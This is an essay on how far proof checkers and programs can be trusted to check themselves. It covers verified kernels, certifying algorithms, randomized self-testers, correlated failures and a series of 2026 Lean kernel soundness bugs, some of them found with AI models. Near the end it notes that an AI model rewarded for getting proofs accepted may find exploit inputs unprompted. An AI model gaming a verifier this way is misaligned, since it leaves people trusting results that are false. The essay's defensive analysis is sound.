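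Davis proved that each higher level is faithful to Level 1, meaning that whenever the higher level accepts a proof of a sentence, a Level 1 proof of that sentence exists. He used Level 11 to find these proofs, then translated them into proofs for the lower levels. Level 1 checks a proof that Level 2 is faithful, Level 2 checks a proof that Level 3 is faithful, and so on. A fault in Level 11 could have wasted his time but could not have made the lower levels accept a bad proof.

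Gödel's theorem does not rule out these proofs because none of them is a proof that Milawa's logic is consistent. If Level 1 could prove 0 = 1, a faithful Level 11 could prove it too. Davis therefore originally had to trust the logic, Level 1, and the software and hardware that ran it. He and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove that the logic is sound and that Milawa's core follows it, down to the machine code. This moved much of the trust from human readers to HOL4.

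### MetaCoq and Lean4Lean

In Rocq and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking a program's type. To do this, the kernel often has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same result, which may involve running them.

MetaCoq, now called MetaRocq, is a type checker for Rocq written and verified in Rocq. Its developers proved that it is correct (whatever it accepts has the right type) and complete (it accepts whatever has the right type) for a large part of the language. They assumed that computations with well-typed expressions always end. Proving this in Rocq would prove Rocq's logic consistent, because any proof of a falsehood could be reduced to one of a few simple forms, none of which proves a falsehood. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if Rocq is consistent, so the developers had to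 either assume that these computations end or prove it in a stronger system.

MetaCoq also assumes that Rocq's *guard checker*, which rejects recursive definitions that might run forever, works correctly. This assumption could in principle be removed. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that the guard checker has been a source of soundness bugs, and that MetaCoq still cannot check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features of the language. MetaCoq's trusted base includes both assumptions and the copy of Rocq that checked the proofs. The work did turn up a bug in Rocq, however.

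Lean4Lean is Carneiro's checker for Lean, written in Lean. He built a complete checker first and left much of the verification for later. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 59 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 45 minutes for the standard kernel. It can also check its own source code, but that alone is weak evidence that it is correct.

MetaCoq's assumption about computations would be false for Lean, where some well-typed expressions are known to run forever. Carneiro instead limits the checker to 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, after which it gives up. This is enough for Mathlib, and it means that he only has to prove that the checker is right when it does give an answer. He has proved this for the main body of the type checker, but the verification is incomplete in several places:

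- It doesn't cover *inductive types*, which Lean uses to define the whole numbers and most other structures.
- It relies on the conjecture that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro had published a proof of this but later found an error in it.
- It doesn't cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems to those already accepted. The result therefore applies only when the existing ones are fixed, and Carneiro considers this the most significant gap.

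The attempt has already exposed a serious bug in Lean's standard kernel. To save time, Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro could not prove that this number was always right, and worked out why. In an expression with about 16.8 million nested layers, the number overflowed, and Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value 0. It then treated the expression as though it contained none of these variables, which made it possible to derive a contradiction. No test had found the bug, since nobody writes such expressions in ordinary work.

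Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash, but they didn't change the definition that Lean reasons about. Carneiro's proof therefore still assumes something about the stored number that is false for enormous expressions, although the program can no longer reach those cases. In principle, a false assumption lets Lean prove anything, so until Carneiro removes it, someone has to check that his proof doesn't depend on the cases where it is false. The trusted base includes that assumption, the unfinished parts and the Lean kernel that checked the proofs.

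### Running the proof on the checker in question

Harrison himself pointed out that if HOL Light has a soundness bug, his theorems may be false, and HOL Light may have accepted them only because of the bug.

Harrison answered that a bug nobody had noticed in any other work was unlikely to appear only in the proof of consistency. This is reasonable if the bug is an accident. A faulty kernel could accept some proof of any statement, but only a proof that exploits the fault, and Harrison was following a standard argument about sets and truth. If the renaming code had been wrong, he would probably have got stuck, as Carneiro did. His success was therefore much more likely if the code was right than if it was wrong. His answer would be weaker if the proof came from someone trying to exploit a bug, or from an automatic search that kept anything the kernel accepted.

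If the proof were readable, people could check that it doesn't exploit a bug in the checker. Constable (2016), in *FOM comment*, quotes Paulson as saying it seems "perverse" to trust proof assistants to verify themselves, so people should be able to read these proofs. Paulson added that at the time they could not.

A more practical remedy is to check the proof with another program. Harrison pointed out that HOL Light can record its proofs in a form that Isabelle/HOL can check. The HOL Light proof could also be replayed in HOL Zero, a small checker that Mark Adams designed for auditing other systems' proofs. HOL Zero rechecks every basic step with its own kernel, so an invalid step accepted because of a bug in HOL Light's kernel would pass only if HOL Zero had a bug that also allowed it. Adams also designed HOL Zero to display theorems unambiguously, which helps with Pollack's worry that a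 screen may misrepresent what a checker has proved. But HOL Zero uses essentially the same logic as HOL Light and is also written in OCaml, so a fault in the logic or in OCaml could cause the same error in both programs.

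## When can a program check its own output?

Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of work, as the unfinished verification of Lean4Lean shows. Often a user only needs to know that one answer is right. For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one, so a short program or a patient person can do the checking.

### Answers that come with evidence

A *certifying algorithm* outputs each answer with a *witness*, evidence that makes the answer easy to check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) report in *Certifying Algorithms* that they know of more than a hundred such algorithms.

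Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. She can draw a *graph*, with a point for each guest and a line between any two who have quarrelled, and ask whether she can colour every point red or green, one colour per table, so that each line joins different colours. If she can, the colouring itself is the witness. Otherwise the witness is an *odd cycle*, a ring with an odd number of lines. For example, Ada has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Ada. If Ada is red, Ben must be green, Cleo red, Dan green and Eve red, but Eve and Ada have quarrelled, so no seating plan can work, however many other guests there are.

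The program finds either witness as follows:

1. Colour one guest red.
2. Give every uncoloured guest who has quarrelled with a coloured one the opposite colour, and record which guest the colour came from. Continue until nobody is left, starting afresh with any group that has no quarrels with the rest.
3. Look for a line whose two ends have the same colour. If there is none, output the colouring.
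4. If there is one, trace the colours of both ends back to the guest where the two trails meet. Since the ends have the same colour, the trails are both even or both odd in length, so together they contain an even number of lines. The line from step 3 makes the total odd and closes the ring.

To check a "no", the host confirms that each quarrel in the ring really happened, that the ring closes, and that the number of quarrels is odd. She doesn't need to know how the program found the ring, or why every graph that cannot be two-coloured contains an odd cycle. Even a broken program cannot give her a genuine odd cycle in a graph that has none, so her verdict doesn't depend on the program working properly. Although the program supplied all the evidence, this is not a self-check because the host verifies that evidence herself.

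Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher came to this approach because of a bug. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tested whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The published algorithm was correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the mistake in the code. They then changed the program so that it supports a "non-planar" verdict by identifying one of two small patterns in the graph that cannot be drawn without a crossing. The finished planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. People have to trust only the checkers, just as they have to trust only the kernel of a proof assistant.

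A valid witness shows that the program's answer is right for one input, but the program may still be wrong on others. The checker can run every time the program does, so it will catch any wrong answer.

McConnell and colleagues consider and reject using a complete record of a program's computation as a witness. Anyone can confirm that the record is accurate, but showing that an accurate record guarantees a right answer amounts to proving the program correct. The ledger program's audit log is such a record and has the same weakness. If a formal proof of the program's correctness already exists, the program text, the proof and the record together do make a witness. McConnell and colleagues use this to show that every deterministic program that accepts all inputs has a certifying version, provided such a proof is available, but they admit that the construction is impractical.

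### Checking a product with coin tosses

Some answers are easy to check without a witness. Schoolchildren used to check multiplication by "casting out nines", a method that al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra. They added the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit remained. For 47 × 13 = 611, 47 reduces to 2 and 13 to 4. The product of 2 and 4 is 8, and 611 also reduces to 8. Some mistakes always pass this check, such as swapping two digits of the answer to get 161, which also reduces to 8.

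Casting out nines checks a calculation by comparing remainders after division by 9. It misses the mistake when 47 × 13 = 611 is written as 161, because swapping the digits changes the result by a multiple of 9. Division by 7 catches this mistake, since 611 leaves a remainder of 2 and 161 leaves none. No single divisor catches every mistake, but a prime chosen at random from a large enough set catches any given mistake with high probability.

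In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds applied randomness to the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so that the last entry is wrong. Freivalds' test has three steps:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
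2. Multiply B by r, which means multiplying each row's entries by the matching entries of r and adding. This gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15). Multiply A by the result, which gives (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15) = (41, 93).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94). If C were the right product, steps 2 and 3 would give the same result. They don't, so C is wrong.

With two columns there are only four possible lists:

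| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

A program can check whether a matrix C equals the product AB by tossing a coin for each column to get a vector r of 0s and 1s, then comparing A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. If C is wrong, it differs from AB in at least one entry. Once the coins for all the other columns are fixed, changing the coin for that entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The difference therefore can't be zero for both results of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the mistake.

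Each round uses new coin flips, so a wrong product passes twenty rounds with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes, so twenty passes give a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favor of a correct product. Each round is a new test, unlike a repeated run of the ledger program's self-check, and the bound holds for any error the program could have made.

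The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications of numbers. One round of the test takes about three million, and twenty rounds take 60 million.

### Calling the suspect program

Freivalds' test never runs the program that produced the answer. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of *program checkers*, which do run it. Such a checker receives a program P, which is supposed to compute some function, and one input x. It may run P on any inputs it likes but does not look at the code. It must meet two conditions, which Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, state with a probability of 2/3 that repetition can increase:

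- If P is right on every input, the checker passes it with high probability.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker fails it with high probability.

If program P is right on input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to run faster than any correct program for the task, so that it can't work out the answer itself, perhaps with the same mistakes.

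Their checker for *graph isomorphism* shows how a possibly faulty program can supply evidence against itself. Two graphs, G and H, are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Wikipedia's *Graph isomorphism problem* describes the setting as an untrusted program P that is supposed to decide this. If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses further calls to P to build up a renaming point by point, and then confirms the renaming directly. If P answers "not isomorphic", there is no renaming to inspect, so the checker does this instead:

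1. Toss a coin to choose G or H.
2. Rename the points of the chosen graph at random.
3. Run P on G and the renamed graph.
4. Report a fault unless P answers "isomorphic" exactly when the coin chose G.

If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P always passes. If they are isomorphic, P's original answer was wrong, and the renamed graph gives no information about which one was chosen by the coin flip. P can only guess, so its chance of passing all twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

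A faulty P can therefore cause a false alarm, but the checker will hardly ever accept a wrong answer. Unlike Roxanne's comparison of her fuel gauge with itself, this check can fail, because the checker has the result of the coin flip and P doesn't.

### Testing a program on random sums

A Blum–Kannan checker checks a program's output on one input at a time. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld designed a *self-tester* to determine whether a program is right on most inputs. It also runs the program only on inputs it selects, and looks for conflicts among the outputs.

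A program P is supposed to double numbers from 000 to 999, keeping only the last three digits of any result. Doubling is *linear*, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, so the tester picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). For x = 312 and y = 845, the sum is 157 after dropping the thousand. A correct program returns 624 and 690, which add up to 314, and it also returns 314 for 157. A program that squared its input would fail this test almost at once.

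The test catches every program that is far from linear, though this is less obvious. The following argument shows that a program that satisfies the equation for nearly all pairs must resemble a single linear function. Let δ be the proportion of pairs that fail the test, and suppose that δ is less than 1/6. For each x, every number r gives an estimate of the value at x, namely P(x + r) − P(r). Let g(x) be the most common estimate.

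1. Choose r and s at random. If P passes the test on the pair x + r and s, then P(x + r) + P(s) = P(x + r + s). If it passes on x + s and r, then P(x + s) + P(r) is also P(x + r + s). Each pair is random, so each fails with probability δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, both pass, and then P(x + r) − P(r) = P(x + s) − P(s). Two random estimates for x therefore agree at least that often.
2. It follows that at least 1 − 2δ of the estimates for x equal g(x). If the most common estimate were rarer than that, two random ones would agree less often.
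3. The function g is linear. For any x and y, choose r at random. By step 2, each of these equations fails with probability at most 2δ: g(x) = P(x + y + r) − P(y + r), g(y) = P(y + r) − P(r), and g(x + y) = P(x + y + r) − P(r). Since 6δ is less than 1, all three hold for some r. Adding the equations for g(x) and g(y) gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).
4. P agrees with g on at least 1 − 2δ of the inputs. Wherever P(x) differs from g(x), at most half of the estimates can equal P(x), so at least half of the pairs that start with x fail the test. If more than 2δ of the inputs were like this, more than δ of all pairs would fail.

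So if P differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, each round has at least a 5% chance of detecting this. Its chance of passing 100 rounds is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The UC Riverside course notes *SelfTestingCorrecting* call a function approximately linear if it passes on at least 91% of random pairs. By the argument above, such a function agrees with some exactly linear function on at least 82% of inputs.

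These figures would be the same for 300-digit numbers, although nobody could try every input. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) describes a later version of the test that adds more than two random inputs at a time and needs correspondingly fewer rounds.

### Correcting a program that is mostly right

A program that passes may still be wrong on the one input its user cares about. Suppose P doubles every number correctly except 417, for which it returns 835 instead of 834. Running it again on 417 gives 835 again. An incomplete lookup table caused a persistent fault like this in the division hardware of one version of the Pentium chip.

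The estimates in the proof also show how to work around P's errors. To double 417, we can choose a random number, say 250, and run P on 417 + 250 = 667 and on 250. P returns 334 and 500. Subtracting 500 from 334 and adding back the dropped thousand gives 834. This helps because P may always be wrong on 417 but is probably right on two random inputs.

Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, calculates the odds for a program P that is right on four-fifths of inputs. Each estimate uses two calls to P, and each call is wrong one time in five, so at least three-fifths of the estimates are right. The most common answer among many estimates is then very likely to be right, with a probability of about 98% for 101 estimates. If P is right on 99% of inputs, a majority of just five estimates is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. This works for every input, including those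 on which P always fails.

The method requires a simple relation between the right answer for one input and the right answers for random others. Warmbrand lists several functions that have one, including remainders, integer multiplication, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, an MIT course handout, notes that the method works only for certain classes of functions. A firm could use it on a program that totals a column of payments, by adding random amounts to the column and subtracting their total afterwards. The firm couldn't use it on the rule about approvals, because whether one payment has enough approvals is unrelated to whether another does.

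### A program that triples

If P triples its input instead of doubling it, then P(x) + P(y) = 3x + 3y = 3(x + y) = P(x + y). P passes every round, just as a correct doubling program would, so any number of passes gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between doubling and tripling. Multiplication by any fixed number from 0 to 999 also passes, so the test cannot distinguish between these 1,000 functions. Random shifts don't help, since they would turn a program that mostly triples into one that triples reliably.

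The test shows only that P's outputs agree with each other. To check that they are correct, the tester needs one outside fact, such as that doubling 1 gives 2. This is enough because a linear function's value at 1 determines all its other values: f(2) = f(1) + f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1), and so on.

However, checking P(1) alone is risky, because a program might triple every number except 1, for which it returns 2. It would pass that check and fail the random sums in at most 3 rounds out of 1,000. The tester should instead choose a random z and check whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 2. The tripling program's output usually rises by 3, so it fails almost immediately. Warmbrand calls this the neighbour test. A program has to pass both this test and the test on random sums.

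Devadas and Rubinfeld give two testers for multiplication of ordinary whole numbers that differ mainly in how they get the total that a program's outputs should add up to. Both use pairs of inputs that add up to a power of two, such as 3 and 5, which add up to 8. Suppose a program P triples its input, so it returns 9 and 15, which add up to 24. The tester for doubling computes the expected total, 16, directly, which is easy because multiplying by a power of two in binary only means adding zeros at the end. P fails because 24 is not 16. The other tester, for programs that are supposed to compute some unspecified linear function, gets the expected total by running P on 8. P returns 24, so it passes as a program that multiplies by 3.

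That tester is correct for its purpose, which is only to establish that P is close to some linear function. Using it to check that P doubles its input would be a mistake, because it takes its standard from P itself. Comparing several programs with each other in this way doesn't help either. Aumann, Hastad and colleagues, in *Linear Consistency Testing*, study a test of whether f₁(x) + f₂(y) = f₃(x + y), which shows whether three linear functions have the same slope, so three programs that all triple their input would pass.

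### What still has to be trusted

All these methods move trust from a complicated program to something simpler, but the checker still has to be correct. McConnell and colleagues suggest making it so short that any competent programmer could get it right, or proving it correct, which is much easier than proving the main program correct. The checker also has to work from the original input, so it should keep its own copy. If the program can alter the input, its witness may be valid only for the altered version.

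The randomized tests also need a good source of random numbers. Suppose a faulty source produces only even numbers, and P doubles even numbers correctly but returns nonsense for odd ones. The sum of two even numbers is even, so P passes every round of the test on random sums, although it is wrong on half of all inputs. Freivalds' test has a similar weakness if the program has access to the random bits before it answers, since it could then return a wrong product that passes. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, propose generating random bits in advance and storing them so that checkers can keep up with real-time systems. This requires that the program under test be unable to read the stored bits.

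The test on random sums also assumes that P's output depends only on its input. A program that remembered its earlier calls could pass by returning any numbers for x and y, and then returning the sum of those numbers for x + y. The test is designed to find mistakes and may not catch a program written to deceive it.

Finally, someone has to state correctly what counts as a right answer. Checking only that a sorting program's output is in order would miss that the program may have lost half of the items. The ledger program could supply a witness for each payment of $10,000 or more by listing the two approvals, which the bookkeeper could quickly look up. This would expose the program's faulty comparison, but not the gap in the rule that lets one clerk give both approvals.

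## Does a second checker solve the problem?

Checkers make mistakes, so an obvious precaution is to use two and accept only what both pass. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same errors.

Suppose a ledger has 10,000 faulty entries, and the firm's program and its bookkeeper each miss 5% of them, or 500. If the bookkeeper's mistakes are *independent* of the program's, she is just as likely to miss an entry the program missed as one it caught. She then misses 5% of the program's 500, so 25 faulty entries (0.25%) get past both. If she instead misses half of the program's 500, then 250 entries (2.5%) get past both. Her own error rate is still 5% if she misses 250 of the other 9,500. So the firm can know exactly how accurate each checker is without knowing how many faulty entries get past both.

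If both always pass a correct entry, a pass from the program alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Passes from both have a ratio of 400 if the two checkers' mistakes are independent, but only 40 if the bookkeeper misses half of what the program misses. If she misses everything the program misses, perhaps because both apply the same bad rule, her pass adds no evidence. Checkers that fail together more often than they would if their mistakes were independent have *correlated failures*.

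### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer uses the output that most of the versions produce. Avižienis and Chen hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, applied 15 geometric conditions to them, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared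 their results with those of a 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. A second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50. Independence would have promised a factor of nearly 2,000. (Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal. Checkers that only accept or reject don't have this advantage.)

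Avižienis and his colleagues objected that the students were inexperienced, the acceptance tests were too light, and the experiment hadn't followed the strict procedures N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, not whether N-version programming is ever worthwhile. They added that Avižienis's own group had used students in its experiments and had seen programs fail together. The objections are a reason not to apply the factor of 50 to professional software, but they do little to support the assumption of independence, which someone would have to demonstrate before relying on it.

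A NASA-sponsored experiment published in 1991 supported Knight and Leveson's finding. Sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for aircraft sensors, and these also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had meanwhile traced the failures in the original 27 programs to particular faults. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same awkward inputs.

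### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why isolating the programmers isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

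Separate programs will normally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. The two rates would be equal only if every input were equally hard.

The same formula applies to checkers. Suppose each checker misses half of the hardest tenth of faults and none of the rest. Each then misses 5% of all faults, and two such checkers both miss 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent across all faults, even though neither checker copied anything from the other.

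Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that the result changes if the two programs are developed by different methods, because what is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so two sufficiently different checkers could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A firm that already has a program to check its ledger's arithmetic would therefore probably gain more from telephoning some of the payees than from buying another arithmetic checker.

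### A fault in the tool that builds the tool

Checkers can also share a fault because the same tool built them. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates readable source code into machine instructions that people mostly can't read. It is itself a program, usually built by an older version of the same compiler.

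Thompson imagined a compiler that someone has altered in two ways. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both alterations to the new copy. The culprit can then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler.

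Programmers often test a compiler by having it compile its own source code and comparing the result with the compiler they started with. This test does not detect the alterations in Thompson's compiler, because the compiler reproduces itself exactly, including the alterations.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to expose such a compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler and T a different one that can compile A's source code.

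1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result A₁.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compile A's source code with A itself, and compare the result with A₂, bit by bit.

A₁ will differ from A, because T and A translate programs into different instructions. But if A faithfully implements its source code, A and A₁ implement the same source code, so they must produce identical files when they compile the same program. If A contains Thompson's alterations, it will add them to its output in step 3, and that file will differ from A₂, which does not have them.

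T can be slow, produce inefficient code, and have bugs, so long as it translates A's source code correctly. It could even contain malicious code aimed at some other program. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to tamper with T as well as A, so that T recognises A's source code and adds the same alterations that were made to A. A user can make this harder by choosing an old or obscure T that the attacker is unlikely to have considered.

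The method also assumes that A always produces the same output from the same input, and that the computer and the program that compares the files can be trusted. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a date that the compiler inserts into its output. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source code contains a secret password, the files will still match, so somebody has to read the source code.

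### Two kernels and a false disproof

The proof assistant Lean stores its proofs in a form that other programs can check. Its official kernel, the small part that has to be trusted, is written in C++, and others have written their own kernels, including nanoda, in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argued for independent checking in March 2026. In June, Lean's developers added in slides that a disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But comparing kernels can't reveal a bad proof that both accept. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a seminar slide on proof systems that check each other's work, concludes that the systems are either all wrong or all right.

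That summer, people began using AI models to look for bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers released a fix on July 22 for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get a false statement accepted. It made little practical difference, since such a program already had cruder ways to do this.

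Three days later Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of the verified proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it wrongly accepted some expressions of another kind. The disproof put one of those expressions in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

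Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

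De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because getting an invalid proof past both kernels took two distinct bugs. That conclusion is reasonable for accidental errors. If each kernel has a fault that affects one proof in a million, and the faults are unrelated, an error will get past both about once in a trillion proofs.

To fool both kernels, an attacker needs an exploitable fault in each and a single proof that triggers both. Suppose each kernel has a 30% chance of containing such a fault, independently of the others. An attacker skilled enough to find and combine the faults then has a 9% chance of fooling both kernels, however rarely either fault would show up in ordinary work. With four kernels, the chance falls to 0.8%. Adding kernels still helps against an attacker, but much less than their record on ordinary proofs would suggest.

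An attacker can also look for users running old versions of a checker. Kumar's disproof would have failed against an up-to-date nanoda, and once a bug report is public, anyone who hasn't installed the fix is easier to fool.

### A spare car on a trailer

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw less value in independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared storing proofs for independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

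Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types of data, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive such definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the code that does this can't lead to a contradiction. He compares this tedious work to breaking rocks. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though in his view far fewer than some other systems.

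Paulson's advice and de Moura's are compatible, since a simple kernel can also have a second kernel to check it. Paulson's complaint about the record soon needed qualifying. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI model to search Lean's kernel and found several more bugs. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. It didn't discover them in ordinary use, as Paulson had wanted, but it would have stopped anyone who tried to exploit them.

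The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them fixed soundness bugs that could make *comparator*, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The other ten were precautions or fixed bugs that comparator already blocked.

### What the kernels had in common

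On August 21 another release fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. They turned out very differently for someone who also used nanoda, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows:

- The official kernel kept a record of earlier comparisons in a way that made its answer depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from this. Nanoda rejected both.
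- The official kernel sometimes failed to recognise a badly formed expression. Nanoda accepted the false proof that used this. Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean, Mario Carneiro's partly verified kernel, did not have the bug.
- A counter in Lean's *runtime*, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean, could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels that don't use the runtime, such as nanoda, were not affected.

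The fault in recognising badly formed expressions is the most worrying for users of two kernels. Nanoda had it too, despite its separate code and different programming language. Kumar's disproof combined two bugs, but an attacker who knew about this fault wouldn't have needed a second one.

Lean4Lean, by contrast, did have the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had adapted its rules for defining types from the official kernel. De Moura thinks that trying to verify this part of Lean4Lean would have exposed the bug, but Carneiro's proof had not yet reached it. Copying makes verification easier, because a proof about Lean4Lean also provides information about the kernel it follows. But copying also makes Lean4Lean's agreement with the official kernel weaker evidence.

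Other kernels are related too. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs different kernels on the same tests, now includes a test based on the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists 19 programs, 15 of which correctly reject the false proof, while an old version of the official kernel accepts it. But the 15 include the current official kernel and its nightly build, so they are not 15 independent checks. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another entry, an experimental kernel that began as a copy of nanoda. If the copied code contains a fault, both kernels will have it.

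Shared libraries cause the same problem. Two kernels with none of their own code in common could still make the same mistake if both relied on GMP, the library Lean uses to calculate with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP had bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept something false, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of these versions. The August release moved to a newer version and limited the size of the numbers the kernel would handle.

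All three of Selsam's discoveries needed specially constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that they matter when checking proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who only check proofs they wrote in the ordinary way. They are more of a concern for anyone who runs Lean on proofs from an AI model rewarded for getting proofs accepted, because the model may find such input without being asked to.

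### When either checker is enough

A second checker reduces errors only if both must agree. If a pass from either is enough, their errors add up. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of faults would together let through 9.75%, nearly twice as many as one alone.

Lean's kernel normally does any calculation in a proof itself, following the logical definitions. To save time, a user can instead have Lean compile and run the calculation, then accept the result as an axiom. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits announced that the two methods disagreed about one function for cutting up text. Given a very large position in the text, the function returned nothing by its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that accepting both answers gives a contradiction, and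 uses that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's last theorem in a few lines.

The kernel had no bug. It accepted the result of the compiled calculation because the user had told it to, so another kernel with the same axiom would have accepted the same false conclusion. But Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the extra one appears on that list. Trail of Bits points out that using the feature adds the compiler to what users have to trust.

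### Verified kernels with different tools

In October 2026 Lean's developers began distributing four additional kernels with Lean: nanoda, Lean4Lean, and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. They also included a command that checks a project with all of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the kernel and its proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

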